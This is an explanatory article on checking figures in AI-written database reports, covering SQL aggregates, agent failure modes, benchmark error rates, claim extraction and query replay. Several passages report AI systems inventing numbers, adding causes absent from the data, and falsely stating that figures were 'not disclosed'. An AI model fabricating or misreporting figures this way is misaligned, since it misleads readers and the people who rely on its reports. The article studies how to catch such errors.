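# Checking the figures in AI-written reports by querying the database again

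## Reports written from a database, and how their figures go wrong

Automated figure checking means recomputing the numbers in a report from the database they came from and flagging any that do not match. Auditors have long done this by hand. Automating it matters now because AI systems write many of the reports. The report writer is a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it) that requests data from an organisation's database and writes up the results. A second program, the checker, then checks the figures. It is usually also a language model with database access, so it can make the same mistakes.

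AI tools already handle more database queries than a team of analysts could redo by hand. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uber's in-house tool QueryGPT handles over 1.2 million interactive queries a month, and that thousands of OpenAI's employees use an internal agent that covers 70,000 datasets.

### Tables, schemas and queries

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row records one thing, such as an order, and each column holds one property of it, such as the date. Tables link through shared identifiers. For example, an order's row carries a customer number, and the row with that number in the customer table gives the name and address. The schema describes the tables, their columns, the type of data in each column and the links between tables. It often gives little information about what the data means. For example,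 a schema may list a column "amount" that holds whole numbers, without noting whether they are dollars or cents.

Take a retailer with five sales regions. Three rows of its table "orders" look like this:

| order_id | order_date | region | customer_id | amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90417 | 2026-07-01 | North | 3312 | 4599 |
| 90418 | 2026-07-01 | East | 1874 | 12950 |
| 90419 | 2026-07-02 | North | 5206 | 899 |

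The amounts are in cents, so the first order came to $45.99. Databases often store money this way because whole numbers add up without rounding errors.

A person or a program gets data out of the table by writing a query, usually in the language SQL. Reports mostly need aggregates, which are single numbers computed from many rows. SUM adds up a column, COUNT counts rows and AVG takes the mean. For the three rows above, the sum of "amount" is 18,448, the count is 3 and the average is about 6,149, or $61.49 an order.

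This query computes the retailer's third-quarter revenue by region:

```sql
SELECT region, SUM(amount) / 100.0 AS revenue
FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2026-07-01'
  AND order_date <  '2026-10-01'
GROUP BY region;
```

The FROM line names the table. The WHERE lines keep the orders dated from 1 July up to, but not including, 1 October. GROUP BY puts those orders into one pile per region, SUM adds up each pile, and the division by 100 turns cents into dollars. The result is a small table:

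| region | revenue |
|---|---|
| North | 1,400,000 |
| South | 1,100,000 |
| East | 920,000 |
| West | 800,000 |
| Central | 600,000 |

The five regions add up to $4.82 million. The same query with second-quarter dates gives a total of $4.30 million, so the growth is (4.82 − 4.30) / 4.30 = 0.121, or 12.1%. The report writer then writes, "Revenue was $4.82 million, up 12%."

That sentence contains two claims. A claim is a statement that contains or implies a figure that can be checked against the database. The printed figure (here $4.82 million or 12%) is the claimed value, and the figure the checker gets by running its own query is the recomputed value.

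### How an agent gets from a question to a paragraph

The report writer has to work out that query itself. It works as an agent, which is a language model running in a loop. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, the result goes back into the model's input, and the model picks again. The agents that Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues tested in *Argo-Bench* (2026) had four tools, which list the tables, describe a table's columns, run a read-only SQL query and run Python code. The query tool displays only the first 50 rows of a result and saves the rest to a file. The test database holds the records of a simulated food-delivery company and has 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows, so much of the work is finding the few relevant tables.

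Writing a full report takes more steps. *DataSTORM* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a planner produces questions in plain English and an executor translates each one into SQL, with up to 15 turns to get the query right. The system stores the best findings and uses them to draft an outline and then each section. A model then flags claims in the draft that the cited source does not support, and the system revises the draft and polishes the whole report.

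A language model types out a number several times before it reaches the reader, first in a summary of the query's result, then in a draft, a revision and the polished text. The number can change each time the model retypes it.

### Where a figure can go wrong

The data can be wrong before anyone writes a query. Suppose a faulty import loaded the Central region's orders twice. The table then holds $1.20 million for Central instead of $0.60 million, and the total comes to $5.42 million. Every query for the total will return that inflated figure, however well the agent writes it.

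The agent next has to choose which data to use. "Revenue", for example, could mean orders placed, orders paid for, or orders paid for and not returned. Tomitsuka and colleagues describe a task that involves such a choice, building a dashboard that compares discount offers for members and non-members. In their simulated company, a member whose card is declined keeps the benefits for only seven days, but the contract stays on record for weeks. In 24 of the failing runs, the agent used the contract dates to decide who was a member. In seven of those runs, every other figure was right to within a few dollars, which makes the error very hard to spot from the output alone.

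Even when the agent chooses the right table, its query can be wrong, and a wrong query will often run without an error. If the retailer's agent joins "orders" to a table of order items, the database repeats each order's amount once per item, so a total counts a three-item order three times. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent had to set two top-five rankings side by side and merged them without specifying how to match their rows. The database paired every row of one ranking with every row of the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows.

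Most failures are silent like this. Yan and colleagues audited 580 runs in which DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent, scored zero, and found that 405 of them (69.8%) had delivered a normal-looking wrong result with no sign of failure, even though DS-STAR checks its own plans and code as it works. They sort the silent errors into wrong scope or selection, wrong transformation, wrong calculation, wrong output, and fabricated data. Wrong scope or selection was the most common, affecting 17.6% of the results DS-STAR delivered. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, trace 90% of the wrong answers in their own tests to bad planning or faulty code, and few to picking the wrong data. Part of the difference is probably in the labels, since a missing filter could count as wrong scope or as faulty code.

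The agent can also misread the query's result. If the query leaves out the division by 100, the database returns 482,000,000. An agent that reads this as dollars writes "$482 million", and one that converts it carelessly may write "$48.2 million". When the result is long, an agent that adds up only the 50 rows displayed gets a total that is too small.

Finally, the report can misstate a correct query result. For example, it might divide the $0.52 million increase by the third-quarter figure instead of the second-quarter one, get 10.8%, and print "up 11%". It might also put South's figure next to North's name. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (Kolli, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors in a working agent at a large online marketplace, with 150 runs on each of two model configurations. The final answer directly contradicted the agent's own query result in 5.3% of runs with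 the faster configuration and 7.3% with the slower, more capable one. These rates understate the problem because they include runs that returned no real data. Only 21% of runs with the faster configuration returned real data, compared with 73% with the slower one. If all the contradictions occurred in those runs, the rates are roughly 25% and 10%. For comparison, the DataSTORM audit found that 10% of the 50 figures it checked did not match the result they cited.

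When models write up figures in prose, they may also add explanations that the data doesn't support. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) reports that models tested on companies' financial filings often attributed a financial change to an outside event, such as an acquisition, that appeared nowhere in the data they queried. An example from the retailer's report would be "Revenue was $4.82 million, up 12% thanks to the new loyalty scheme". Both numbers are right, but nothing in the orders table supports the reason.

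### How common wrong figures are

The most direct count for whole reports comes from *MM-ReportBench* (Lin and Tang, 2026), a benchmark, or standard set of tasks for comparing models. Lin and Tang gave 20 models 386 report-writing tasks based on 185 real tables from finance, manufacturing, healthcare, education, retail and IT operations. Each task supplies one or more tables and an instruction, and the model writes an article-length report, with charts if it can produce them.

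The automatic scoring includes a checker much like the retailer's. A program pulls out the sentences that contain numbers and turns each into a question. Three code-writing models answer the question independently by running SQL on the source tables, and the number passes if at least two agree within 1%. The factual score, out of 100, averages the result of this check with a measure of how many key findings the report covers.

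| Type of system | Models tested | Best factual score |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| Text and images | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-VL-235B | 57.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Able to run code | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Coder-32B, TableGPT2-7B | 59.4 (DeepSeek-R1) |
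| Deep research agents | Gemini, ChatGPT and Perplexity versions | 58.1 (Gemini) |

Lin and Tang also read 200 randomly chosen reports by hand. Of these, 38.5% contained invented or wrong numbers, the most common fault. These numbers often looked plausible but were off by a factor of ten or came from another column. In 22% of the reports a chart didn't match the data, and in 14% the model had mixed up several tables.

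A report counts toward the 38.5% if even one of its figures is wrong, so the error rate per figure can be much lower. If each report held 20 figures and each went wrong independently, an error rate of about 2.4% per figure would produce that result. The 38.5% also has a sampling margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

It is less clear which model or models wrote these reports. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Table-to-Multimodal Report Generation*, an earlier paper from the same group (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives the same 38.5% as the rate for DeepSeek-R1 alone, a model from early 2025. If that attribution is right, the number describes one ageing model and not the field. The earlier paper also reports that 24.6% of reports still had wrong numbers when a system verified its drafts with SQL while writing them. Checking during writing therefore seems to help, but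 it still leaves many reports with errors.

The newest models in the table are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and stronger ones have come out since. In *Structured Composition of Verifiable Atomic Insights for Table-to-Report Generation*, Lin, Liu and Tang (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on whole reports using T2R-Bench, an older set of report-writing tasks. The model scored 64.61%, an average of its scores for numerical accuracy, coverage and general quality.

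For later models, the evidence comes from single answers and filed results rather than reports. In Argo-Bench, from October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 34.8% of the 210 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 27.6%. These low rates overstate the problem for ordinary figures, because the tasks include forecasting and catching fraudsters. On finance tasks, the two models averaged 90.0 and 85.8 points out of 100. Results were worse on dashboards. Across all 14 models tested, 66.9% of the dashboard tables with the right structure scored zero on their values, though Opus 5.5 averaged 84.6 points on the dashboard tasks.

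In *Era by Eon* (2026), another test of agents on company records, Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly in 18 of 24 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 13, each in the better of two set-ups. On one question involving conflicting amounts, only 7 of 36 runs across all the agents produced the right answer, six of them by Claude Fable 5.1.

These results suggest that the better models now make fewer errors, and that many of the remaining errors come from choosing the wrong record or definition. Recomputing a figure exposes a tenfold slip, but it can miss a wrong definition, because the second query may use the same definition and return the same wrong number.

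### Verdicts, and the two ways to get one wrong

The checker returns one of three verdicts for each claim. "Confirmed" means the recomputed value matches the claimed value. "Contradicted" means the two values differ by more than the comparison rule allows. Some allowance is necessary, or the checker would reject "up 12%" when the exact figure is 12.1%. "Not enough information" means the data the checker can read neither confirms nor contradicts the claim.

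A checker using the retailer's orders table marks "Revenue was $4.82 million" as "confirmed". If the report swaps two digits and prints $4.28 million, the verdict is "contradicted". "Returns in the West fell by 5%" gets "not enough information" because the table doesn't record returns, though the sentence may well be true. Kolli and colleagues use a similar verdict, "unknown", when they grade agents. They leave it out of the pass rate and report separately how many cases could be decided. Without that second number, a checker could appear perfect even if it decided almost no cases.

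When the checker does reach a verdict, it can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a correct claim that the checker flags as wrong. For example, if it sums the "amount" column without converting cents to dollars, it gets 482 million instead of the report's 4.82 million and flags a correct figure. A false confirmation is a wrong claim that the checker accepts. In the doubled import example, the report gives $5.42 million, and the checker gets the same total because it sums the same duplicated rows.

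Someone has to spend a few minutes in the database looking into a false alarm, but will usually find the mistake. Nobody looks into a wrong figure that the check has confirmed, so it goes out in the report marked as correct.

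## Finding the figures to check and what each one claims

A checker can recompute a figure only once it knows what the figure measures. Suppose the retailer's report contains this passage:

> The North was the largest region. Its revenue reached $1.40 million that quarter, and most of its orders came from returning customers, which shows how well the loyalty scheme is working.

Three claims here can be checked against the orders table, including two that contain no digits. The remark about the loyalty scheme is an opinion, so a query can't check it. The second sentence can't be checked on its own, because a query needs a region in place of "its" and start and end dates in place of "that quarter".

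### Splitting sentences into claims

Lee, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *EVERGREEN*, describe a checker for summaries that a language model writes from a table, such as a summary of thousands of restaurant reviews. Evergreen prepares the text in two steps. A model first breaks each sentence into a list of claims. The model then takes each claim in turn, with the whole summary as context, and replaces vague references such as pronouns and partial names. For the passage above, the result might be:

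- The North had the highest revenue of the five regions in the third quarter of 2026.
- The North's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.40 million.
- More than half of the North's orders in the third quarter of 2026 came from returning customers.
- The North's orders show that the loyalty scheme is working well.

The first line required a guess, since "largest" could also refer to the number of orders or customers. The last line shouldn't be sent to the database, but splitting alone doesn't remove it. Evergreen borrows its two steps from an earlier method, SAFE. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) tested SAFE on answers from Microsoft's Copilot. SAFE extracted something from 99.5% of the sentences that contained a factual claim, but also from 93.5% of the sentences that human readers thought contained none.

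Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, takes two steps before it splits sentences into claims. The first removes opinions, advice and speculation, including from sentences that also state facts. The second looks for ambiguity, as in "Revenue in the North and East rose 12%", which could describe each region or the two combined. If the surrounding text doesn't show which is meant, Claimify sets the whole sentence aside. It also puts words it has inferred in brackets, as in "Revenue rose 12% [from the second quarter]", so that a reader can see what the report left out. Claimify found claims in 93.9% of the sentences that contained them and correctly skipped 88.3% of the others.

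If a figure checker sets a sentence aside, any clear claim in that sentence also goes unchecked. The checker should list such sentences under "not enough information" so that someone can look at them.

### Causes and forecasts

Fact-checkers sorted claims by kind before language models did. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018) separates quantities in the past or present from predictions, claims about correlation or causation, and personal experience. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), Luo, Gong and colleagues use similar categories to decide how to check each of 77,272 claims from 1,440 AI-written memos. Their program looks up reported values, recalculates changes, searches company filings for any stated cause, and compares forecasts with management's published outlook.

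A checker with only a database can do the first two. In the earlier example, "up 12% thanks to the new loyalty scheme", it can confirm the 12% but not the reason. It has to treat the number and the cause as separate claims, because marking the whole sentence "confirmed" would also mark the unchecked explanation as confirmed.

A forecast such as "Revenue will reach $5.2 million next quarter" can't be checked yet because the table has no rows for that quarter. The sum comes back empty, and a checker that treats this as zero could wrongly flag the claim. Kannan, Banafar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?*, compared companies' promises at their stock-market launch with later filings. Their rules don't let annotators mark a promise "not delivered" before its deadline. The checker can, however, test "The finance team forecasts $5.2 million" if the database stores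 the team's forecasts.

### The parts of a claim

Before the checker can write a query, it needs up to eight pieces of information:

- **Measure:** the quantity, such as revenue.
- **Aggregation:** the calculation, such as a sum or an average.
- **Population:** the set of things the claim covers, such as all the retailer's orders.
- **Filter:** any condition that narrows the population, such as "in the North".
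- **Period:** the start and end dates.
- **Unit:** dollars, cents, percent or a plain count.
- **Precision:** how finely the report states the figure.
- **Baseline:** for a change, the earlier or other value it starts from.

For the two claims in "Revenue was $4.82 million, up 12%", most of the parts come from outside the sentence:

| Part | "$4.82 million" | "up 12%" | What the sentence leaves open |
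|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Order amounts | Order amounts | Before or after refunds? With or without sales tax? |
| Aggregation | Sum | Percentage change between two sums | |
| Population | All orders | All orders | Do cancelled or wholesale orders count? |
| Filter | None | None | Does the figure cover all five regions? |
| Period | Third quarter | Third quarter | Calendar or fiscal quarter? |
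| Unit | Dollars | Percent | |
| Precision | Nearest $10,000 | Nearest whole percent | Rounded or cut off? |
| Baseline | None | Second quarter, $4.30 million | Last quarter, or the same quarter last year? |

The answers can change whether a figure passes the check. If revenue was $4.60 million in the third quarter of last year, a checker that uses that quarter as the baseline will calculate growth of 4.8% and flag a correct 12% as wrong. If the checker can find the company's own definitions, they should settle questions such as how to treat refunds and tax.

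Fiscal quarters are easy to misread. Luo and colleagues print a memo on the retailer Home Depot, whose fourth quarter of fiscal 2024 ended on 2 February 2025. The source files map that quarter to the first calendar quarter of 2025. The memo gives net sales of $39.7 billion for the quarter, but sales of $52.8 billion for building materials, $51.8 billion for decor and $48.6 billion for hardlines. Together the three product lines come to almost four times the company's quarterly total, so their figures are almost certainly for the full year, although the memo doesn't mark them as such. The checker labelled all three claims "partially verified".

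### Six types of claim, and the query for each

Once the parts are in place, the checker needs to know how to test the claim. Lee and colleagues studied summaries produced by customers of Snowflake, a database company, and found six common types of claim. In their notation, *R* is the set of rows the claim covers, *t* is one row, and φ(*t*) is a condition that is true or false for that row. ∃ means "there is at least one" and ∀ means "for every".

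| Type | Formula | Example | What the query does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | ∃*t* ∈ *R*: φ(*t*) | "Some orders came to more than $100" | Looks for one such row |
| Universal | ∀*t* ∈ *R*: φ(*t*) | "No order came to more than $5,000" | Looks for one row that breaks the rule |
| Cardinal | ∃≥*k* *t* ∈ *R*: φ(*t*) | "At least 10,000 orders came from the North" | Counts the rows and compares the count with *k* |
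| Proportional | ∃≥*ρ* *t* ∈ *R*: φ(*t*) | "At least a quarter of orders came from the North" | Divides that count by all rows and compares the share with *ρ* |
| Ordinal | rank(*G*, φ) = *r* | "The North had the most orders over $100" | Counts per region, ranks the regions and reads off the North's rank |
| Nested | *Q*₁*G* ∈ 𝒢: (*Q*₂*t* ∈ *G*: φ(*t*)) | "Every region had at least two orders over $1,000" | Tests each region, then tests the results |

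The ≥ sign can change to >, <, ≤, = or ≠, so "exactly 240 customers" is also a cardinal claim. For an ordinal claim, *f*(*G*, φ) is the count or share in group *G*, and *V*(φ) is the set of distinct values of *f* across all the groups. The rank is then

rank(*G*, φ) = |{*v* ∈ *V*(φ) : *v* > *f*(*G*, φ)}| + 1

or one more than the number of distinct higher values. Tied groups share a rank.

In the nested formula, 𝒢 is the set of groups, and *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ stand for any of the tests in the first four rows. The example in the table joins "every" on the outside to "at least two" on the inside, and in SQL it becomes a query within a query:

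```sql
SELECT MIN(large_orders) >= 2 AS claim_holds
FROM (
  SELECT region,
         COUNT(*) FILTER (WHERE amount > 100000) AS large_orders
  FROM orders
  WHERE order_date >= '2026-07-01'
    AND order_date <  '2026-10-01'
  GROUP BY region
) AS per_region;
```

The inner query counts each region's orders above 100,000 cents. The outer query tests whether the smallest of those counts is at least two. (A region with no orders at all would drop out of the inner result, and the query could then confirm a false claim.)

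Evergreen follows the same pattern, except that its rows are mostly text. To check the claim "All McDonald's locations have multiple complaints about poor service quality", a language model labels whether each review complains about poor service. Ordinary database operations then count the complaints at each location and check that every count is at least two.

All six types count rows, so "Revenue was $4.82 million" doesn't fit any of them. It does fit an older definition in *Scrutinizer* (Karagiannis, Saeed and colleagues, 2020), which treats a claim as a comparison between a query's result and a stated value. When the report prints the value, the claim is correct if the relative difference between the two is below a set error rate. For revenue, the query returns a sum and the stated value is $4.82 million.

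### How well Evergreen did

Lee and colleagues tested Evergreen on 32 claims, 16 of them wrong, about three sets of restaurant reviews and three sets of customer-support conversations, each with about 1,200 to 3,200 rows. With Claude Opus 4.6 labelling the rows, Evergreen flagged all the wrong claims and two correct ones. Its precision (the share of flagged claims that were wrong) was 0.89, and its recall (the share of wrong claims it flagged) was 1.00. Its F1, which combines the two, was 0.94. The same model's F1 was 0.81 when it just read as much of the data as would fit and gave a verdict.

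Evergreen's remaining errors came from mislabelled rows, which matter most when a claim gives an exact count or ranks two groups that are close. Reading so much text is also expensive, costing about $5 per claim with Opus. A checker that sums the retailer's "amount" column avoids both problems.

The 0.94 needs some caution because the test is small and shares the system's logic. The reference answers came from a version of Evergreen itself, with handwritten queries and three other models voting on each row. The labels look sound, since one of the researchers labelled 104 of those row-level decisions without seeing the votes and agreed with 98.1% of them. The researchers also gave Evergreen the 32 claims instead of having it extract them, so the score doesn't measure how many claims the first two steps miss.

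### Figures with no digits in them

A checker that looks only for numerals, like the one in MM-ReportBench, will skip "most", "doubled" and "the largest", although each implies a figure. "Doubled" means the new value is twice the old one, "the largest" means rank 1, and "most" means more than half. The North was the largest region, but it took only $1.40 million of the $4.82 million in revenue, or 29%, so "most revenue came from the North" is false.

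Other words have no fixed value. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) explains that "all" and "some" mean the same in any context, while the threshold for "many" or "few" depends on the subject. Karagiannis and colleagues met this problem in an International Energy Agency report with 1,539 statistical claims in 7,901 sentences. For the claim that oil use "scarcely grows", their system computed a yearly increase of 0.012 million barrels a day and left a person to judge whether "scarcely" was fair. Lee and colleagues instead gave their system thresholds, such as at least 10% for "common". This makes the claim testable, but the verdict then depends on the threshold, so the checker should print the threshold next to the result.

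A statement that a figure is missing is also a claim. The Home Depot memo lists comparable sales growth as "not disclosed", though the company's earnings release gives 0.8%. The agent that wrote it, Codex running GPT-5.5, made 132 false statements of this kind across its 360 memos.

### What extraction gets wrong

Missed claims are the hardest fault to notice, since the checker's output doesn't list them. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) compared a model's list of claims in tweets about a US election with a human list and found a full or partial match for 190 of 338 claims (56%). Kannan and colleagues had ten models look for forward-looking claims in long stock-market filings. The models found between 18% and 83% of the claims that human annotators had marked, and at least 82% of what each model extracted matched no marked claim. Promises in legal prose are harder to identify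 than a figure like "$4.82 million", so a figure checker should do better.

In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people an article based on film data and a tool that highlights claims. Of the 161 highlighted claims, the model supplied 88 and the readers added 73. Not all 73 are claims the model missed, because seven readers began by highlighting by hand, and the tool dropped the model's highlight wherever a reader had marked the same passage.

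Extraction can also lose part of a claim. If "Revenue from returning customers in the North rose 12%" becomes "Revenue rose 12%", the checker tests a different claim and may reach the right verdict only by luck. Metropolitansky and Larson measured this by checking each extracted claim twice against web search results, once as extracted and once with all its context restored. The verdict changed for roughly one claim in eight with each of the four methods they tested. Some of those changes probably came from the second search finding different pages, which wouldn't happen with a database.

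One remedy is to keep the qualifiers attached. *TriQua* (2026) extracts each fact as a base statement with its qualifiers and treats them as one item. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) splits the claim but scores each piece of evidence against the full original claim.

Splitting the text into too few claims also causes problems. In the Home Depot memo, the extractor put gross profit, operating income, net earnings, earnings per share and customer transactions into one claim. Three of the five figures matched, so the verdict was "partially verified", and a reader can't tell from that which two to look up.

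### How many claims were checked, out of how many

The Home Depot memo yielded 47 claims. Luo and colleagues' program verified 14, partially verified 11, refuted 7, couldn't resolve 4 and set aside 11 as uncheckable. The 7 refuted claims are 15% of all the claims, 19% of the 36 checkable ones, or 33% of the 21 that were either verified or refuted. A reader who sees only "14 claims verified" can't work out any of these percentages. It would be more useful to write "47 claims found, 36 checkable, 21 settled (14 verified, 7 refuted)."

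Even these counts depend on how the extractor divides the text. The memo states three times that sales per square foot were $556.90. The program refuted the figure twice but marked it "partially verified" the third time, in a table row that also gave a growth rate.

Coverage also shrinks when a checker looks only at cited claims. In the AI-written research reports that *DEER* (2025) examines, 62.5% of the checkable claims have a citation, so such a checker would miss the other 37.5%.

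The checker undercounts the claims in a report. Luo and colleagues reviewed 500 extracted claims by hand and found that 96% had the right boundaries, but a sample of extracted claims doesn't include any that were missed. To estimate how many the checker misses, someone has to mark every claim on a few pages and count how many of those it also found. If it found 45 of 50, a report with 47 extracted claims probably contains about 52.

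## Re-running the query behind a figure

The simplest way to check a figure is to run its query again and compare the results. This check, called replay, works only if the report writer records the query with each figure. The recorded query specifies the table, the filter and the period, so the checker doesn't have to work them out from the sentence.

### The record for the $4.82 million

For the retailer's revenue figure, the record might look like this:

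```
figure:      4.82 million dollars, in "Revenue was $4.82 million, up 12%."
query:       SELECT SUM(amount) / 100.0 AS revenue
             FROM orders
             WHERE order_date >= '2026-07-01'
               AND order_date <  '2026-10-01'
result:      4820000.00  (row 1, column "revenue")
run at:      2026-10-05 09:14 UTC
data as of:  2026-10-05 02:00 UTC
account:     report_reader
```

The software that runs the queries should write this record, because a language model that writes out its query afterwards may write a slightly different one. The record should include the account because a database can show different rows to different accounts. It needs the row and column when a result holds several numbers. For example, the query for revenue by region returns five numbers, and a checker that looked for the printed number anywhere in that result would accept a report that gave South's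 $1.10 million as North's revenue.

Research archives faced the same problem before language models wrote reports. In its guidelines, the Research Data Alliance (RDA, 2025) recommends that archives store each query with a timestamp and, ideally, a checksum of its result. A checksum is a short code computed from the data. It changes if any value changes, so a checker can compare long results without keeping full copies. The RDA also recommends a fixed sort order, because the same rows in a different order would normally give a different checksum. The 2015 version of the guidelines allows the timestamp to be either the time the data was last updated or the time the query ran, and the record above includes both.

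Replay then takes four steps:

1. The checker looks up the record for the printed figure. If there is no record, the verdict is "not enough information".
2. It makes sure that the query only reads data, then runs it from the recorded account.
3. It compares the new result with the stored one.
4. It rounds the new result to the precision of the printed figure and compares the two. Here 4,820,000 becomes 4.82 million, so the verdict is "confirmed".

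None of these steps needs a language model, and it's safer to keep one out of the comparison. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), an agent tried to reproduce 1,695 numerical claims from 20 scientific papers. The agent's own claim of success didn't count. A model extracted the agent's results, and fixed code then compared the numbers. By this comparison, the agent reproduced 1,299 claims (76.6%), came close on 76 and failed on 320.

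### What replay catches and what it misses

Replay gives the checker three numbers to compare, and the pattern usually points to the cause:

| Printed figure | Stored result | New result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.82 million | 4,820,000 | 4,820,000 | None, the figure matches |
| $4.28 million | 4,820,000 | 4,820,000 | Someone or something miscopied the result |
| $4.82 million | 4,820,000 | 4,790,000 | The data has changed, so the figure is out of date |
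| $5.10 million | No record | Nothing to run | The model invented the figure or took it from an unrecorded step |

An invented figure can also have a reference to a real query, and then it fails the check in the same way as a miscopied one. For the third row, the checker needs an earlier snapshot of the database to confirm that the figure was right when the report writer printed it.

Misrounded figures also fail this check. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) describes an agent that ran a chemistry simulation and had to pick the resulting pH from several options. The agent's output file contained 2.75065 and the right answer was 2.751, but the agent truncated the number instead of rounding it and picked the wrong option.

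Re-running a query can give a different result even when the original figure was right. A query for "the last 90 days" covers different days when the checker runs it a week later, so the record should contain the actual dates. A query that takes the first 50 rows without sorting them may also return different rows the next time.

Re-running a query can't catch a mistake in what it calculates. If the retailer's finance team doesn't count cancelled orders as revenue but the query includes them, both runs give the same wrong total. Re-running also misses the doubled import of the Central region's orders, because both runs count the duplicates.

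More elaborate checks on the query still miss many of these errors. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes an analytics agent whose software checks that each query applied the filters its metric requires, covered the right period and returned no impossible values. These checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed them in one test were wrong, as were 8 of 24 in another. The checks take their definitions from the same source as the agent, so a mistake in a definition can go undetected.

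### Replay in a working product

Singh and Sharma (2026), in *From Question-First to Analyst-First*, describe a commercial reporting system that runs a form of replay before it publishes anything. The agent gives each figure an "evidence query", and ordinary software runs that query and compares the result with the value the report computed. If *d* is the report's value and *e* is the evidence query's result, the figure passes when

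|*d* − *e*| / max(|*d*|, |*e*|, ε) ≤ 0.01

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The two values must therefore agree within 1%. If one figure fails, the system hides the whole page of figures and charts it belongs to, and if every page fails, it holds back the report.

The report's value and the evidence query's result come from separate calculations, so this check can also expose an error in one of them. But the agent sets up both, so it could use the same wrong definition twice. Singh and Sharma say that passing the check doesn't show that a metric's definition is right. Their evidence comes from one customer, for whom the system produced seven accounting reports, and they didn't measure how many errors the check stopped.

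Their system also writes its commentary after the check, so the commentary can still contain a miscopied figure. A checker should compare the figures in the final text with the query results.

### DataSTORM's audit of 50 figures

How useful replay is depends on how often figures go wrong after the query and how often the query itself is wrong. Liu and colleagues measured both for DataSTORM. They took 50 figures at random from 18 of its reports on armed conflicts, choosing only figures backed by a SQL query. For each figure, one of the authors read the query, the table it returned and the rows behind the figure, then answered two questions separately:

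| Question | Yes | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the figure match the cited result? | 43 (86%) | 5 (10%) | 2 (4%) |
| Does the query answer the question? | 47 (94%) | 0 | 3 (6%) |

All five definite errors arose between the query result and the written report, where replay can catch them. If every "unsure" figure were also wrong, replay would catch seven wrong figures and miss at most three.

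A model checks DataSTORM's drafts, so either it missed the five errors or later rewriting introduced them. A mechanical comparison at the end would catch the errors in either case.

The audit is weaker evidence that the queries were right. With only 50 figures, the true rate of mismatches could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. If 3% of queries were wrong, a sample of 50 would still contain no wrong ones about one time in five. The person labelling the queries had also helped build the system and judged each query by reading it, so they could easily have accepted a query that looked right but was wrong.

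The database was fairly simple, too. It holds 1.6 million conflict events in 31 columns, so the agent was unlikely to pick the wrong table, unlike an agent choosing among Argo-Bench's 235 tables. DataSTORM also has a module that makes related queries use the same filters, which may have prevented some errors.

In a newer study, *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite pattern. They gave three agents 540 questions about American companies' financial filings and scored 4,369 of the numbers in the answers. The numbers matched the digits and arithmetic of their sources 99.0% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, 98.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 95.2% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Among the claims that failed at least one check, between 67.5% and 81.8% had the right number for the wrong thing. For example, when asked how many shares the Point72 group held in a games company, GPT-6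 Astra answered 256. That number was in the filing, but it was the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. A check against the cited source alone would pass the answer of 256.

Part of this gap comes from how Zhu and colleagues count. They ignore scale when they compare digits, so they class "$0.54 million" for $542 as the right number with the wrong unit, but replay would flag it. They also chose questions that contain traps. Questions about group holdings made up 11% of the set but accounted for 44% of the errors where the number was right but was given for the wrong thing. On ordinary financial statements, such errors affected only 0.7% to 5.4% of the scored numbers.

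The two studies also used different models and tasks. DataSTORM ran on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and its figures went through several rewrites. The agents in NumTrace were newer, quoted the lines they used and wrote short reports. Replay probably catches a good share of the errors in long reports that a model has rewritten several times, and a smaller share where models copy figures accurately but the definitions are tricky. It requires little beyond running the original queries again, so it makes sense to use it on every figure that has a record.

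### Proof-Carrying Numbers

A checker can also catch copying errors without running the query again, by comparing the text with the values the model received. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a four-step method of this kind, developed at the World Bank for chatbots that answer questions from official statistics.

First, the program that fetches the data attaches an identifier to each value, along with what the value measures, the country or other entity, the date and the unit. Solatorio calls this stored record a "structured claim". Second, the instructions require the model to wrap every number it takes from the data in a tag containing that identifier. Third, before the answer appears on screen, a verifier in the display software looks up the identifier and compares the tagged number with the stored value. Fourth, the software puts a mark next to the number if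 the two match and a warning if they don't. A number without a tag gets no mark.

What counts as a match depends on a policy declared in advance:

| Policy | The number passes if |
|---|---|
| Exact | It equals the stored value |
| Rounded | The two are equal after rounding both to a set number of decimals |
| Alias | It is the same value on an approved scale, such as thousands |
| Tolerance | It is within a set margin and the text includes a word such as "about" |

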